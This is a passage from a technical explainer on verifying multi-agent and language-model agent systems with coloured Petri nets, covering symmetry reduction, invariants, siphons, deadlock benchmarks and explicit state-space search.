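| Two-way ring | y = next(x) or x = next(y) | 20 | 20 |
| One-way pipeline | y = x + 1 | 9 | 1 |

The first count is 10!, and the second is 9! because the orchestrator must stay where it is. In the third topology, the members of each team can change places in 3! ways, and the three teams can change places in 3! ways, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296. The two-way ring allows ten rotations, each with or without a reflection. In the pipeline, only the first agent has no incoming link, so it cannot move. The second agent cannot move either, because only it receives from the first, and the same reasoning applies to each later agent.

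Removing a single link can eliminate most of the symmetry. *A linear time algorithm for the orbit problem over cyclic groups* (2014) gives the example of a ring that becomes a line when one connection is cut, leaving reflection as the only nontrivial symmetry. For ten agents on a two-way ring, the cut reduces the number of relabellings that preserve the links from 20 to 2, including the one that leaves every agent in place.

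These counts limit how much a search can save by treating relabelled markings as one. On a two-way ring, at most 20 markings can merge into one, so the basic pool's 17,664 markings would reduce to no fewer than 884. When all agents are interchangeable, only 30 remain. A counted net cannot represent the ring, because it records how many agents are waiting but not whether they are neighbours. *Model Checking in Bits and Pieces* (2013) reports that savings are similarly limited in other regular networks, such as meshes and hypercubes, where they are usually at most proportional to the number of processes.

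Agents on a ring have similar surroundings, because each has one neighbour on either side. *Model Checking in Bits and Pieces* calls a matching between two agents' surroundings a *local symmetry*. If relabellings can move any agent into any other's position, as on a ring, the method in *Symmetry Reduction for the Local Mu-Calculus* (2019) needs to analyse only one representative agent and its neighbourhood. This can take exponentially less computation than searching the entire state space. However, the local check generally over-approximates the agents' behaviour, so it can report errors that cannot actually occur.

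### Symmetry that the notation misses

Software that reads symmetry from a net's declarations may find fewer relabellings than the graph allows. The full version of *Canonical Representations for Direct Generation of Strategies in High-level Petri Games* (2021) says that a symmetry in a symmetric net consists of one permutation for each colour class. The product colour (team, worker) combines two classes with three members each, so the software finds 3! × 3! = 36 relabellings. These can swap worker numbers 1 and 2 in all three teams at once, but not in one team alone.

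The modeller could instead divide the nine workers into three fixed subclasses, one for each team. The software can then rearrange the workers within each team independently, which gives 3! × 3! × 3! = 216 relabellings, but it can no longer swap one team for another. The graph has 1,296 relabellings in both cases.

Which notation is better depends on the markings. Suppose one worker in each team is waiting and everyone else is idle. All 27 such markings are equivalent in the graph. Subclasses put them in a single group, whereas the product colour splits them into three: those where all three waiting workers have the same number, those where only two share a number, and those where all three numbers differ. If only one worker in the whole system is waiting, the product colour puts all nine markings in one group, and the subclasses produce three groups, one for each team.

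The successor function has a similar limitation. Rotations preserve next(x), but reflections make it return the previous agent. Software that accepts only permutations that preserve the order therefore finds just 10 of the 20 relabellings that leave the two-way ring unchanged.

Storing the topology in tokens can recover the missing symmetry. The nine workers form one undivided class, and a place, Members, holds pairs of a worker and a team. A transition that sends a request within a team takes (x, t) and (y, t) from Members and returns them. The declarations now treat all workers alike, and exactly 1,296 relabellings of the workers leave the contents of Members unchanged once the team names are rearranged to match. The same technique works for the place Links in an irregular network.

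This makes it harder to decide whether two markings are equivalent, because the software must find a relabelling that matches the links as well as the agents' states. Counterexamples also become harder to read, because a reader who sees "worker 5" has to look up its team in Members, whereas the colour (B, 2) includes the team. A modeller who needs to explain a failure to the team responsible may prefer the product colour even though it captures less symmetry.

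### Shared actions and shared data

A guard determines which agents may interact, and the modeller must also decide how they interact. In a *shared action*, one transition changes both agents at once. With *shared data*, one agent changes its own state and the other reads the result later. This reading is represented by a *read arc*, which requires a token in a place but does not remove it.

*Asynchronous Multi-Agent Systems with Petri nets* (Adobbati and Mikulski, 2025) compares shared actions with shared data in Petri nets whose places hold at most one token. Its running example has two trains that need to pass through a tunnel and a controller that admits one at a time. With shared actions, a train and the controller make certain moves together. With shared data, the controller sets a signal that the train reads before entering.

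As in the approval pool, combining the agents as a net takes much less space than building one joint state machine. If the example had ten trains with three states each and a controller with 11, the net would have 41 places, while the agents' states would have 3^10 × 11 = 649,539 combinations, some of them unreachable. Adobbati and Mikulski conclude that the composed net can be exponentially smaller than the composed state machine even in the worst case. In the best case, the net has one transition for each named action. But if several agents have multiple versions of an action, the net needs a transition for each combination, so three versions in one agent and three in another give nine transitions.

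They also prove that the composed net has the same reachable behaviour as the corresponding joint state machine, so, as with folding, composition does not reduce the number of markings an exhaustive search must visit.

The choice between actions and data can change what the model allows. In the shared-data version of the tunnel, a fast train can pass through repeatedly before the controller withdraws its permission, while the other train waits. The approval pool would have the same fault if *start* read an approval as a flag instead of taking a token. An agent could then act twice on one approval, and several agents could act on it at once.

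When agents share data, the modeler must also decide what each agent can see. If the controller publishes a single status with three values, each train can tell whether the other has permission. Separate yes-or-no signals keep that information private, but Adobbati and Mikulski warn that more variables can make the combined system larger.

They show how to translate in both directions. Translating shared data into shared actions leaves the global net the same size. In the other direction, each shared transition involving n agents becomes 2n transitions, because each agent must begin and finish its part separately, and the net gains n places. For example, if any two of ten agents could share the action *endorse*, the replicated net would have 90 *endorse* transitions, one for each ordered pair. Translating them would produce 360 transitions and add 180 places.

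As with the endorsement split into two steps, the longer version can show a deadlock that doesn't appear in the shorter one. If two agents can take part in either of two shared actions but not both, each may begin a different one and wait forever for the other agent to join.

Adobbati and Mikulski avoid the deadlock by putting the agents in a fixed order, which determines who begins each action. No two agents are then interchangeable, as with a scheduler that prefers lower numbers. Having the requesting agent always begin would keep them interchangeable, but agents 4 and 7 could then begin requests to each other and both get stuck.

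### Agents that start other agents

In the models so far, the agents and links stay the same throughout a run, but in some current systems they change. From discussions with a selection of companies in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely designed systems of connected agents. The exceptions included coding tools, in which an orchestrator starts worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel.

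The modeller can add a place, Spare, that holds a fixed stock of unused identities for new workers. Giving each new worker a new number instead would make the set of markings infinite, as with the request counter. The transition *spawn* takes an identity y from Spare, puts it into Idle and puts the pair (x, y) into a place called Parent, where x is the agent that started y. When y finishes, the transition *retire* removes the pair and returns y to Spare. This adds two places and two transitions, whatever the size of the stock.

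The stock of spare identities limits how many agents can run at once. Reid and colleagues recommend such a limit as a safeguard for real platforms, so a modeller can often take the number from the system's configuration. If the platform has no limit, a search with nine spare identities does not rule out a failure that requires ten.

The number of possible parent-child trees depends heavily on whether workers can start other workers. With ten agents running and agent 1 at the root, there is only one possible tree if agent 1 starts all the others, but there are 10^8, or 100 million, if every agent can start others. Counting trees that differ only in how the nine workers are labelled as the same reduces this to 719. The drawings of the two nets differ only in a guard on *spawn*, x = 1, which allows only agent 1 to start others.

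Reid and colleagues also describe workers that keep running after their orchestrator has stopped. The model represents this as a marking with x in Spare while Parent still holds (x, y). If *spawn* then reuses the identity x, the abandoned worker y appears to belong to the new agent, so the resulting marking looks normal. An inhibitor arc can prevent this by keeping x out of Spare until Parent holds no pair that begins with x. The real platform needs a corresponding mechanism, such as a shutdown signal that passes from each agent to the workers it started.

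### Links that form during a run

If the links are tokens, agents can create and remove them by firing transitions. *Canonical Representations for Direct Generation of Strategies in High-level Petri Games* (Gieseking and Würdemann, 2021) gives a small example with three computers, one of which must become the server. Before the choice, all three are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in six ways. After the choice, only the other two can be swapped. Each connection pairs a computer with the server it has chosen, so the same net covers all three possible outcomes.

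*An Operational Semantics of Graph Transformation Systems Using Symmetric Nets* (2019) applies symmetric nets to graph transformation systems, in which rules rewrite a graph step by step. Such rules can add or remove agents as well as links.

The net can stay small while the number of possible topologies becomes enormous. Ten agents have 45 possible two-way connections. If each can be present or absent, there are 2^45, or about 35 trillion, sets of connections, before counting what the agents are doing. Counting graphs that differ only in how the agents are labelled as one reduces this to 12,005,168. Limiting connections helps more. If each agent can have at most one partner at a time, there are 9,496 possibilities. Relabelling reduces these to six, because only the number of pairs, from zero to five, matters. An analyst therefore benefits greatly from checking whether the real software imposes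 such a limit.

### Agents run by several organisations

Compactness also depends on whether the modeller knows every agent's template. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the rules that bind every pair of interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls all the agents and can inspect their designs and permissions, so one template with a colour set is a realistic model wherever it runs many copies of the same design. Some of the systems Reid and colleagues encountered had very simple topologies, in which one agent passed a query to a specialist and often only one agent was active at a time. But an organisation can mistakenly place its system in this tier. If a customer's agent contacts a company's service agent, the system includes an agent the company does not control, and the model needs a template for it.

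Under *federated governance*, several organisations agree on common rules and share infrastructure, but each governs its own agents. Suppose three organisations each contribute three identical agents. If all nine agents use the same template, a product colour (organisation, agent) works as it did for the teams, and the real system can have up to 1,296 relabellings. If each organisation has its own design, the net needs three templates and the system can have at most 216 relabellings.

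If an organisation does not reveal its template to the others, the modeller can substitute one that allows every move the shared protocol permits. That one template can cover several undisclosed designs, provided that the shared infrastructure enforces the protocol instead of leaving enforcement to a contract.

In *open environments*, agents meet unknown counterparties without a central authority. The modeller does not know how many counterparties there are or how they work. Adobbati and Mikulski define the *universal closure*, a construction that can stand in for these counterparties. It keeps the known agent and lets every outside value that the agent reads change arbitrarily, one value at a time. An agent with three states that reads two yes-or-no signals becomes a model with 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states, however many counterparties might set the signals.

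This encoding is extremely compact, but it can't be used to trace a failure to a particular counterparty, and it includes sequences of signals that no real counterparty would send. A safety property that holds for all of these sequences also holds against any stranger who can affect the agent only through those signals. Liveness is more difficult because the net version of the construction assumes that every possible change to an outside value happens infinitely often. A proof that an agent eventually gets a reply would therefore rely on strangers continuing to respond.

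Identities are also less reliable in open environments. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary of the report by Reid and colleagues, describes a *Sybil attack*, in which one agent presents itself as many. Suppose the approval pool requires two endorsers, y and z, with the guard y ≠ z. An agent that has registered two identities satisfies this guard alone. If colours have the form (owner, identity), a stricter guard can require two different owners. That guard describes the real system only if the system's identity service can establish who controls each agent.

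## Proving properties from the structure of the net

Some properties of a net follow from its arcs alone, so an analyst can prove them with a little algebra, without listing any markings. The same proof often covers every population size. The algebra is simplest when tokens have no identity, as in the counted version of the approval pool.

### The incidence matrix and the state equation

A transition in a counted net changes the marking by the same amount every time it fires. The *incidence matrix* C records these changes, with a row for each place and a column for each transition. Its entries are

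C(p,t) = W(t,p) − W(p,t),

the number of tokens that t puts into p minus the number it takes out. For the approval pool this gives:

| | *request* | *start* | *finish* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Waiting | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Acting | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Approvals | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Let the *firing vector* y record how many times each transition has fired since the initial marking M₀. The current marking is then

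M = M₀ + C·y.

This is the *state equation*. Suppose ten agents sharing two approvals have made five requests, three starts and one finish. Idle holds 10 − 5 + 1 = 6 tokens, Waiting holds 5 − 3 = 2, Acting holds 3 − 1 = 2, and Approvals holds 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. The equation leaves out the order of the firings, which matters in the real net because the third start has to come after the finish.

### Invariants

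An *invariant* is a weighted sum of tokens that no transition can change. To find the invariants of the pool, write i, w, a and f for the weights of Idle, Waiting, Acting and Approvals. The weighted changes in each column must add up to zero:

- *request*: −i + w = 0
- *start*: −w + a − f = 0
- *finish*: i − a + f = 0

The first equation gives w = i, the second then gives a = i + f, and the third adds nothing new. Setting i = 1 and f = 0 produces the weights (1, 1, 1, 0), and setting i = 0 and f = 1 produces (0, 0, 1, 1). Every other invariant of the pool is a combination of these two. Both sums keep their initial values, so in every reachable marking

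Idle + Waiting + Acting = N

Acting + Approvals = K.

The number of approvals cannot be negative, so Acting ≤ K, which means at most K agents can act at once. Neither N nor K appears in the matrix, so the calculation is the same for ten agents as for 30,000.

Invariants can also expose modelling errors. If *finish* lacks its arc to Approvals, the third equation becomes i − a = 0, which forces f = 0, and the second invariant disappears. The bound Acting ≤ K still holds, since a pool that loses approvals never has too many agents acting, so an analyst who checked only the bound would miss the error. Analysts can catch such errors by listing in advance which quantities should stay constant and investigating any that are missing from the computed invariants.

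Sometimes one row of the matrix is enough. Gu and Zhu consider approvals that an agent uses up for good. The transition *approve* puts a token into the place Approved, and *execute* removes it. The row for Approved gives

M(Approved) = M₀(Approved) + y(approve) − y(execute) ≥ 0,

so executions can never outnumber approvals, counting any that were there at the start. If *execute* only tests the approval, by taking the token and putting it straight back, the two changes cancel in the matrix, and the row places no limit on executions.

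A modeller can also start from a limit on firing counts and add a *monitor place* that enforces it. The pool's limit is y(start) − y(finish) ≤ K. Its monitor place is Approvals, which has K initial tokens, an arc to *start* and an arc from *finish*.

### Siphons and the two-approval variant

The invariants prove that the pool respects its limit but not that it keeps working. Analyzing deadlocks requires another structure, the *siphon*, which is a set of places where every transition that adds a token to the set also removes one. If a siphon becomes empty, no transition can refill it.

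Suppose that each action now needs two approvals and that agents collect them one at a time. A new place, Holding, contains the agents that have one approval. The transition *request* works as before, and three others replace *start* and the old *finish*:

- *first* takes an agent from Waiting and one approval, and puts the agent into Holding.
- *second* takes an agent from Holding and one approval, and puts the agent into Acting.
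- *finish* takes an agent from Acting, returns it to Idle and returns two approvals.

The set {Approvals, Acting} is a siphon because only two transitions put tokens into it, and both also take one out. *Finish* takes a token from Acting when it puts tokens into Approvals, and *second* takes one from Approvals when it puts a token into Acting. The siphon can become empty because *first* removes an approval and puts the agent into Holding, which is outside the set. When K agents hold one approval each, no approval is free and nobody is acting, so no agent can ever obtain its second approval.

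The invariants of the new net show exactly when this can happen:

Idle + Waiting + Holding + Acting = N

Holding + 2·Acting + Approvals = K.

If Approvals and Acting are both zero, the second equation becomes Holding = K, and the first then requires N ≥ K. A pool with fewer agents than approvals therefore never empties the siphon. Such a pool also never deadlocks, because the siphon is empty in every deadlock. When no transition can fire, Idle and Acting are empty. If an approval were free, Waiting and Holding would be empty too, leaving no agents in the net, so Approvals must also be empty.

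Two agents sharing three approvals never deadlock, because if each holds one, one of them can take the third and act. Three agents sharing the same three approvals can deadlock after six firings, in which each agent makes a request and takes one approval. A pool of 30,000 agents would need 30,001 approvals to rule out deadlock by the number of approvals alone.

Changing the protocol is easier. As with the two endorsements, a single transition that takes both approvals at once avoids the deadlock, as long as there are at least two approvals. Another option is to add a transition *release* that lets an agent in Holding return its approval. The set {Approvals, Acting} would then no longer be a siphon, because *release* puts a token into it without taking one out. Agents could still pick up approvals and put them down forever, so a proof that they make progress would need a fairness assumption.

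Language-model agents get into such standoffs. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested five models on Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, in which agents sit in a ring and each needs the two forks beside it to eat. When five agents acted simultaneously without communicating, the deadlock rate ranged from 25 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 90 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, over 20 to 30 runs per model. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13 per cent of runs.

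These rates use a loose definition of deadlock. The benchmark records a deadlock whenever every fork is taken and no agent has two, even though agents may put forks down again. It also counts runs that reach the limit of 30 time steps before every agent has eaten enough. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, deadlocked in 60 per cent of runs even when agents took turns, which Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute to excessive waiting. The structure of the net determines whether a standoff is possible, but not the rate, which depends on the agents. Doubling the ring to ten agents left the standoff possible but reduced Gemini's rate from 90 to 10 per cent.

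Breaking the symmetry also helped. When a prompt told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left, Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 runs, though the 95 per cent confidence interval for the deadlock rate still extends to 16 per cent. A prompt cannot guarantee that agents will follow the rule, but a structural proof is possible if software enforces an order.

Esparza, Raskin and Welzel (2021), in *Computing Parameterized Invariants of Parameterized Petri Nets*, give such a proof for a ring in which agent 0 takes its forks in the opposite order from everyone else. Agents and forks have numbers from 0 to n − 1. The last agent takes fork n − 1 first and then fork 0. Write wait(i) = 1 if agent i holds only its first fork, eat(i) = 1 if it holds both, and free(i) = 1 if fork i is free. Two of the invariants are

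eat(0) + free(0) + eat(n−1) = 1

eat(n−2) + eat(n−1) + free(n−1) + wait(n−1) = 1.

For three or more agents, these two equations imply that some agent can always move. If an agent is eating, it can finish. If no agent is eating, the first equation shows that fork 0 is free, so the last agent can take fork 0 if it already holds its first fork. If it doesn't, the second equation shows that its first fork is free, so it can take that fork.

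Esparza and colleagues found five invariants for this system by having a user guess general forms, which a program then checked. Their fully automatic method also proved that the system cannot deadlock, but it needed ten properties instead of five. A person's guess can therefore make a proof shorter and easier to read, and the proof's correctness still does not depend on that person.

### When the entries are functions

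In the coloured pool, the incidence matrix has the same shape, but the numbers in the agents' rows become functions. For example, the entry for Waiting and *start* is −x, which removes whichever agent the binding assigns to x. The weights of an invariant also become functions, and multiplying a weight by an entry means composing the two functions.

Giving Idle, Waiting and Acting the weight x makes every column x − x = 0 or, where there are no agents to move, simply 0. The resulting invariant is an equation between multisets:

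M(Idle) + M(Waiting) + M(Acting) = Agent,

where Agent contains each identity once. It means that agent 7 is always in exactly one of the three places, which the total N does not establish. The check also catches the mistyped *finish* that puts y into Idle instead of x, because its column becomes y − x, which is not zero when x and y differ.

Finding such an invariant is harder than checking one. Ordinary elimination solves linear equations by dividing by coefficients, but here the coefficients are functions, and many functions have no inverse. For example, the function that turns a pair (x, y) into x discards y, so y cannot be recovered from the result. The function All has no inverse either, because it gives the same set for every agent.

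Researchers have avoided the problem by restricting the nets. *Semi-automated Verification of Symbolic Invariants In Extended Symmetric Nets* (Capra, 2026) reviews this work. In 1991 Couvreur and Martínez published an algorithm for nets whose functions commute, meaning they give the same result when applied in either order. Couvreur, Haddad and Peyre extended it to unary regular nets and unary predicate/transition nets in 1993. In 2007 Evangelista, Pajault and Pradat-Peyre published an algorithm for *simple well-formed nets*, a class of symmetric nets without guards. Even the guard x ≠ y, which prevents an agent from endorsing itself, puts a model outside that class.

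A 1991 method by Silva and colleagues uses generalised inverses, which exist even for functions that lose information. In principle it covers all coloured nets, but Capra reports that nobody has automated it because computing the inverses symbolically is impractical.

### Checking symbolic invariants with SNexpression

SNexpression is a command-line program that simplifies expressions built from the arc functions of symmetric nets. In *General composition for Symmetric Net arc functions with applications* (2021), Capra, De Pierro and Franceschinis addressed a restriction on which functions the underlying calculus could compose. In *SNexpression* (2025), they added a component that works with whole matrices of expressions.

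Capra uses the program to check candidate invariants without the earlier restrictions on functions. The user multiplies a candidate by each column of the matrix and checks whether every product reduces to 0. This method relies on the calculus always reducing an expression equivalent to zero to the symbol 0. A companion paper by Capra, also from September 2026, presents the same method with largely the same examples.

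Capra gives an abstract example that is small enough to work through by hand. It can be read as a model of agents that work in pairs, with each token's colour giving an agent's team. The place Pairs holds pairs (c₁, c₂), and Singles holds agents working alone. The transition *split* breaks up any pair, and *join* combines two single agents from the same team.

| | *split* | *join* |
|---|---|---|
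| Pairs | −(c₁, c₂) | +(c, c) |
| Singles | c₁ + c₂ | −2c |

The candidate counts both members of each pair and each single agent. Its weight for Pairs is the function that turns (c₁, c₂) into c₁ + c₂, and its weight for Singles leaves c as it is. The two products are

- *split*: −(c₁ + c₂) + (c₁ + c₂) = 0
- *join*: (c + c) − 2c = 0.

The total number of agents from each team across both places is therefore constant. For example, if the net starts with two (A, B) pairs, both split, and the two agents from team A then join, Pairs contains (A, A) and Singles contains two B's, so there are still two agents from each team.

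The algebra proves only that the sum of the colours in the pairs and those in the other place is constant. Capra describes this invariant as showing that the two always match, but in the example one place now contains only A's and the other only B's.

Capra narrows the search for candidates by using the *skeleton* of the net, a counted net that replaces each function with the number of tokens it produces. Every symbolic invariant corresponds to a numerical invariant of the skeleton. In the example, the skeleton's invariant is 2·Pairs + Singles, so a matching candidate needs a function that produces two tokens for Pairs and one for Singles. The reverse does not hold, because the skeleton in another of Capra's examples has an invariant that no symbolic invariant matches.

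The skeleton exists only if each arc function always produces the same number of tokens. In the pool where agent 7 fails to return its approvals, *finish* produces one approval for most agents and none for agent 7. The modeller would first have to split *finish* into two transitions, one for each case.

Much of the procedure is still manual. The user has to propose the candidates. SNexpression cannot directly compose functions that produce multisets, so the user must also rewrite these functions as sums of terms in which no colour occurs more than once. Capra outlines how to generate a complete family of invariants from the skeleton but gives no algorithm.

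The papers also describe two ways to prove properties that ordinary invariants cannot. *Coloured flows* track which colours are present but not how many tokens have them, so they can apply to nets in which the number of tokens grows without limit. Inductive proofs show that a property holds initially and that every firing preserves it, and they can take account of inhibitor arcs. A person currently derives the simplification rules for these proofs by hand.

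Each elementary calculation took a few milliseconds on an ordinary Core i5 computer. But the examples have only two to five places, and none models language-model agents. They show that the algebra works on difficult arc functions, but not that a team could use it on a full agent platform.

### Compactness and transparency

Folding a net moves information from the drawing into the inscriptions. In the replicated pool, the arcs show which agents may send requests to which others. In the coloured net, a ring and a fully connected group can have the same drawing and differ in a guard or an arc expression. A reviewer who does not read the inscriptions may approve a model without seeing the rules for who can send requests to whom.

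Unfolding the net puts these rules back into the drawing, if the computation finishes. Bilgram and colleagues noted in 2022 that no program had yet unfolded the largest versions of two Model Checking Contest nets, FamilyReunion and DrinkVendingMachine, under contest conditions. The approval pool is much easier to unfold. With 30,000 agents, its unfolded matrix has 90,001 rows and 90,000 columns but only 240,000 nonzero entries. A basis for its invariants has 30,001 members, but a reader can recognise the pattern without inspecting them all, since there is one for each agent and one for the approvals.

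Other results are harder to interpret. Capra models a factory with n production lines that each process workpieces of k types. The transition *load* moves one workpiece of every type from a common store to a line. One symbolic invariant is that the number of workpieces of each type stays constant. For two lines and two types, the unfolded net has eight minimal invariants instead of this one. Two of them each count a single type in the store and on both lines. The other six mix the types, for example by counting type 1 in the store, type 2 on the first line and type 1 on the second. These six hold because *load* always moves complete sets, but their usefulness is not immediately obvious.

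The number of minimal invariants can also grow very fast. Each one combines one type for the store with one type for each line, all chosen independently, so n lines and k types give k^(n+1) minimal invariants. Capra gives the number as n²·k, which is correct for two lines and two types but not in general. Three lines with two types have 16 minimal invariants, not 18. Ten lines with ten types have 100 billion. A basis of 100 is enough to generate all 100 billion by addition and subtraction, but a program that lists every minimal invariant would not finish in practice.

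An analyst who wants a structural proof can therefore unfold the net, count its tokens or reason symbolically:

| | What the proof covers | What can go wrong | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfold | One value of N, with every agent named | The net is too large, or nobody can interpret the invariants | Multiply the weights by the matrix and confirm that every column gives zero |
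| Count | Often every N, but only totals | A transition that compares identities loses its guard | Repeat the algebra by hand and read each guard in the coloured net |
| Reason symbolically | Often every N, with identities | A user writes the wrong candidate or misreads a valid one | Recompute each column and compare with an unfolding for two or three agents |

All three checks are much easier than finding the invariants, and the reviewer does not have to trust the program that found them. If the net is unfolded, the reviewer also needs to know that the translation is correct. A quick test for the pool is to count its places and transitions, which should number 3N + 1 and 3N. For symbolic work, the program GreatSPN can unfold a symmetric net and compute the numerical invariants for comparison.

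Counting is the easiest option to misuse. A limit such as Acting ≤ K that holds in the counted net also holds in the coloured one, but freedom from deadlock does not carry over, as in the pool where agents may not approve their own requests. Reviewers should therefore accept a proof on the counted net more readily for a limit than for progress.

For a model with simple arc expressions, like the approval pool, it makes sense to keep the coloured net as the reference, prove the limits on the counted net, and unfold a small instance to check the translation. Symbolic reasoning is more worthwhile when the property depends on identities and the population is too large to unfold.

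### Where structural proofs fall short

The state equation can admit markings that the net never reaches, because its matrix records only how each transition changes the counts. Suppose that ten agents are either Ordinary or Reviewers, and only a reviewer can change anyone's status. The transition *grant* needs one reviewer and turns an ordinary agent into a reviewer. The transition *revoke* needs two reviewers and makes one of them ordinary. The matrix lists *grant* as −1 for Ordinary and +1 for Reviewers, and *revoke* as the reverse, which leaves out the requirement that a reviewer be present.

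If all ten agents start as ordinary, no transition can fire, so there will never be a reviewer. Yet the state equation allows any number of reviewers from zero to ten, because it doesn't capture the fact that {Reviewers} is a siphon, which stays empty if it starts empty.

If one agent starts as a reviewer, the state equation still admits a marking with no reviewers. The net can't reach that marking because {Reviewers} is also a *trap*, a set of places such that every transition that takes a token out of the set also puts one in. A trap that contains a token can never become empty. *Structural Invariants for Parametric Verification of Systems with Almost Linear Architectures (2019)* explains that an analyst can compute such facts directly from the structure of the net and its initial marking. As *Structural Invariants for the Verification of Systems with Parameterized Architectures (2020)*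 notes, the markings that the traps allow include every reachable marking, but they may also include unreachable ones.

Esparza and colleagues describe a procedure that adds these facts as needed for a proof. A solver looks for a marking that violates the desired property but satisfies every constraint found so far. The procedure then looks for an invariant, siphon or trap that excludes this marking, and repeats. If the solver finds no more violations, the property holds. If nothing excludes the latest violation, the method fails to establish whether the net can reach it. For a fixed population, an exhaustive search may settle the question.

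Some nets have no useful invariants. In a protocol that Capra analyses, a node sends a message to all the others, and each recipient broadcasts an acknowledgement. With ten nodes, one token in the sender's place becomes nine messages, so an invariant must give that token nine times the weight of a message. But a delivered message can also become a single token in the sender's place, which requires equal weights. Both conditions hold only if the weights are zero. Agents that broadcast requests to one another could cause the same difficulty.

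A correct invariant can also be too weak to prove the property of interest. Gu and Zhu model a software-release agent as a net with 20 places and 18 transitions. Invariants cover every place, which proves that the net has finitely many markings. One invariant allows a single token to be either in the place for a normal release or in the place for a release published during a freeze, so it cannot rule out the forbidden release, which the uncontrolled net can reach. Gu and Zhu use the net's 32 reachable markings to compute the controls that prevent this release.

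Starvation is also hard to settle from structure. If a firing vector y satisfies C·y = 0, its firings would return the net to its starting marking. In the replicated pool, one firing each of *request*₂, *start*₂ and *finish*₂ forms such a vector. If agent 2 repeats this cycle forever while agent 1 waits, agent 1 never acts. The algebra identifies the cycle, but the analyst must still show that the pool can reach a marking where the cycle begins and that the real scheduler would allow the cycle to continue.

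## Searching every state of a fixed population

If the population is fixed and its reachable markings fit in memory, a program can visit every one of them to settle the questions that structural proofs leave open. *Explicit model checking* does this one marking at a time. The program starts with the initial marking in a queue. It repeatedly takes a marking from the queue, fires each binding the marking enables, and looks up each result in a table of the markings found so far. It adds new markings to both the table and the queue, and stops when the queue is empty.

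To check a safety property, the program tests each new marking and stops at the first violation. If it has recorded which firing first produced each marking, it can trace the violation back to the initial marking. If it explores markings in first-in, first-out order, no shorter run leads to a violation. To check a liveness property, the program looks for a reachable dead end or loop on which the required event never occurs.

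For ten agents and two approvals, the search finds 17,664 markings and tries 130,560 firings. A marking with a free approval enables ten bindings, one for each agent. When both approvals are in use, the waiting agents cannot move, so a marking enables six bindings on average.

As the pool grows, memory soon becomes the limit. Two bits are enough to record one agent's state, so a bare table of markings takes about 8 GB for 24 agents and about 19 GB for 25. The larger table exceeds the 16 GB that the Model Checking Contest gives each program.

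Many programs save memory by storing sets of markings in a *decision diagram*, a graph in which each path represents one marking and paths share their common parts. The pool's diagram can have one level for each agent and one for the approvals. Each level needs only one node for each possible number of acting agents counted so far, because that number determines which continuations are allowed. Thirty nodes are therefore enough to store all 17,664 markings, and the diagram still records each agent's state separately. The diagram can become much larger if the agents' states depend on one another in more complicated ways.

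### Merging markings that differ only in names

*Symmetry reduction* avoids visiting equivalent markings in the first place. Let σ be a relabelling of the agents, and let σ(M) be the marking in which σ(x) replaces every agent x in M. The relabelling is a *symmetry* of the model if it leaves the initial marking unchanged and preserves firings:

if t with binding b leads from M to M′, then t with binding σ(b) leads from σ(M) to σ(M′).

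Two markings are equivalent if some symmetry turns one into the other. The *quotient graph* has one node for each class of equivalent markings, and an arrow from class A to class B if some firing leads from a marking in A to a marking in B. Because symmetries preserve firings, if one marking in A has a firing into B, they all do. Every real run therefore follows a path in the quotient graph, and every path corresponds to at least one real run.

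The quotient gives the right answer for any property built from conditions that relabelling cannot change, such as "more than two agents are acting" or "no transition can fire". A node of the quotient cannot record whether agent 7 is acting, because this can be true of one marking in a class and false of another.

In the approval pool, every relabelling is a symmetry, and the numbers of waiting and acting agents determine the class. The classes therefore correspond to the markings of the counted net. For K no larger than N, their number is

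(N + 1) + N + … + (N − K + 1) = (K + 1)(N + 1) − K(K + 1)/2.

Ten agents with two approvals give 33 − 3 = 30 classes, and a thousand agents give 3,000. Here, however, the software derives the classes from the coloured model, so it still accounts for any guard that compares identities.

The ten agents can be relabelled in 3,628,800 ways, but the largest class contains only 3,150 markings because swapping two idle agents doesn't change the marking. Similarly, the 20 symmetries of a two-way ring could reduce the number of classes to 884 at best, but 986 remain because some markings are unchanged by a rotation or reflection.

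### The symbolic reachability graph

Grouping markings into classes saves nothing if a program must list them all first. *Stochastic Well-Formed Colored Nets and Symmetric Modeling Applications*, by Chiola, Dutheillet and colleagues, restricts the syntax of coloured nets so that software can build the symbolic reachability graph directly from classes. Capra notes that this graph is strongly bisimilar to the ordinary one, so every step in one graph has a matching step in the other.

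A *symbolic marking* replaces named agents with groups and their sizes. In the earlier marking, agent 3 is acting, agents 4 and 7 are waiting, the other seven are idle and one approval is free. Its symbolic marking has a group Z₁ of seven agents in Idle, Z₂ of two in Waiting and Z₃ of one in Acting. This symbolic marking covers 360 ordinary markings.

To fire *start* symbolically, the program chooses a group for the variable x instead of an agent. Only Z₂ is in Waiting, so the firing proceeds as follows:

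1. Split Z₂ into a group of one, which stands for x, and a remainder of one.
2. Apply the ordinary firing rule, which moves x to Acting and uses up the approval.
3. Merge x with Z₃, since both are now in Acting and nothing else distinguishes them.
4. Renumber the groups in a fixed order.

The result has seven agents idle, one waiting and two acting. This single step replaces 720 ordinary firings, two from each of the 360 markings. The whole graph for ten agents has 30 nodes and 65 arrows.

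The last step puts the symbolic marking into a *canonical form*, a description that is the same for every member of a class. Without it, the program could explore the same class twice under different descriptions. In the basic pool, listing the groups in the order Idle, Waiting, Acting is enough.

Canonical forms are harder to find when tokens contain pairs of agents. In the version with endorsements, Inbox holds a pair for each open request. If all ten agents are waiting and each has asked one colleague, there are 9^10, or 3,486,784,401, possible sets of requests. They form only 2,273 classes, but to recognise a class the program has to check whether two networks of requests have the same shape. This is the graph isomorphism problem, for which no known algorithm is guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

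Counting the requests each agent has sent and received is a quick way to determine whether two markings are equivalent in many cases, but not all. If six agents ask one another in a single ring, each sends one request and receives one, and the same is true if they form two separate rings of three. These two markings are not equivalent, so a program that merged them could miss an error. If a program cannot determine whether two markings are equivalent, it can safely keep both, although this may make the graph larger.

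### Adding rates

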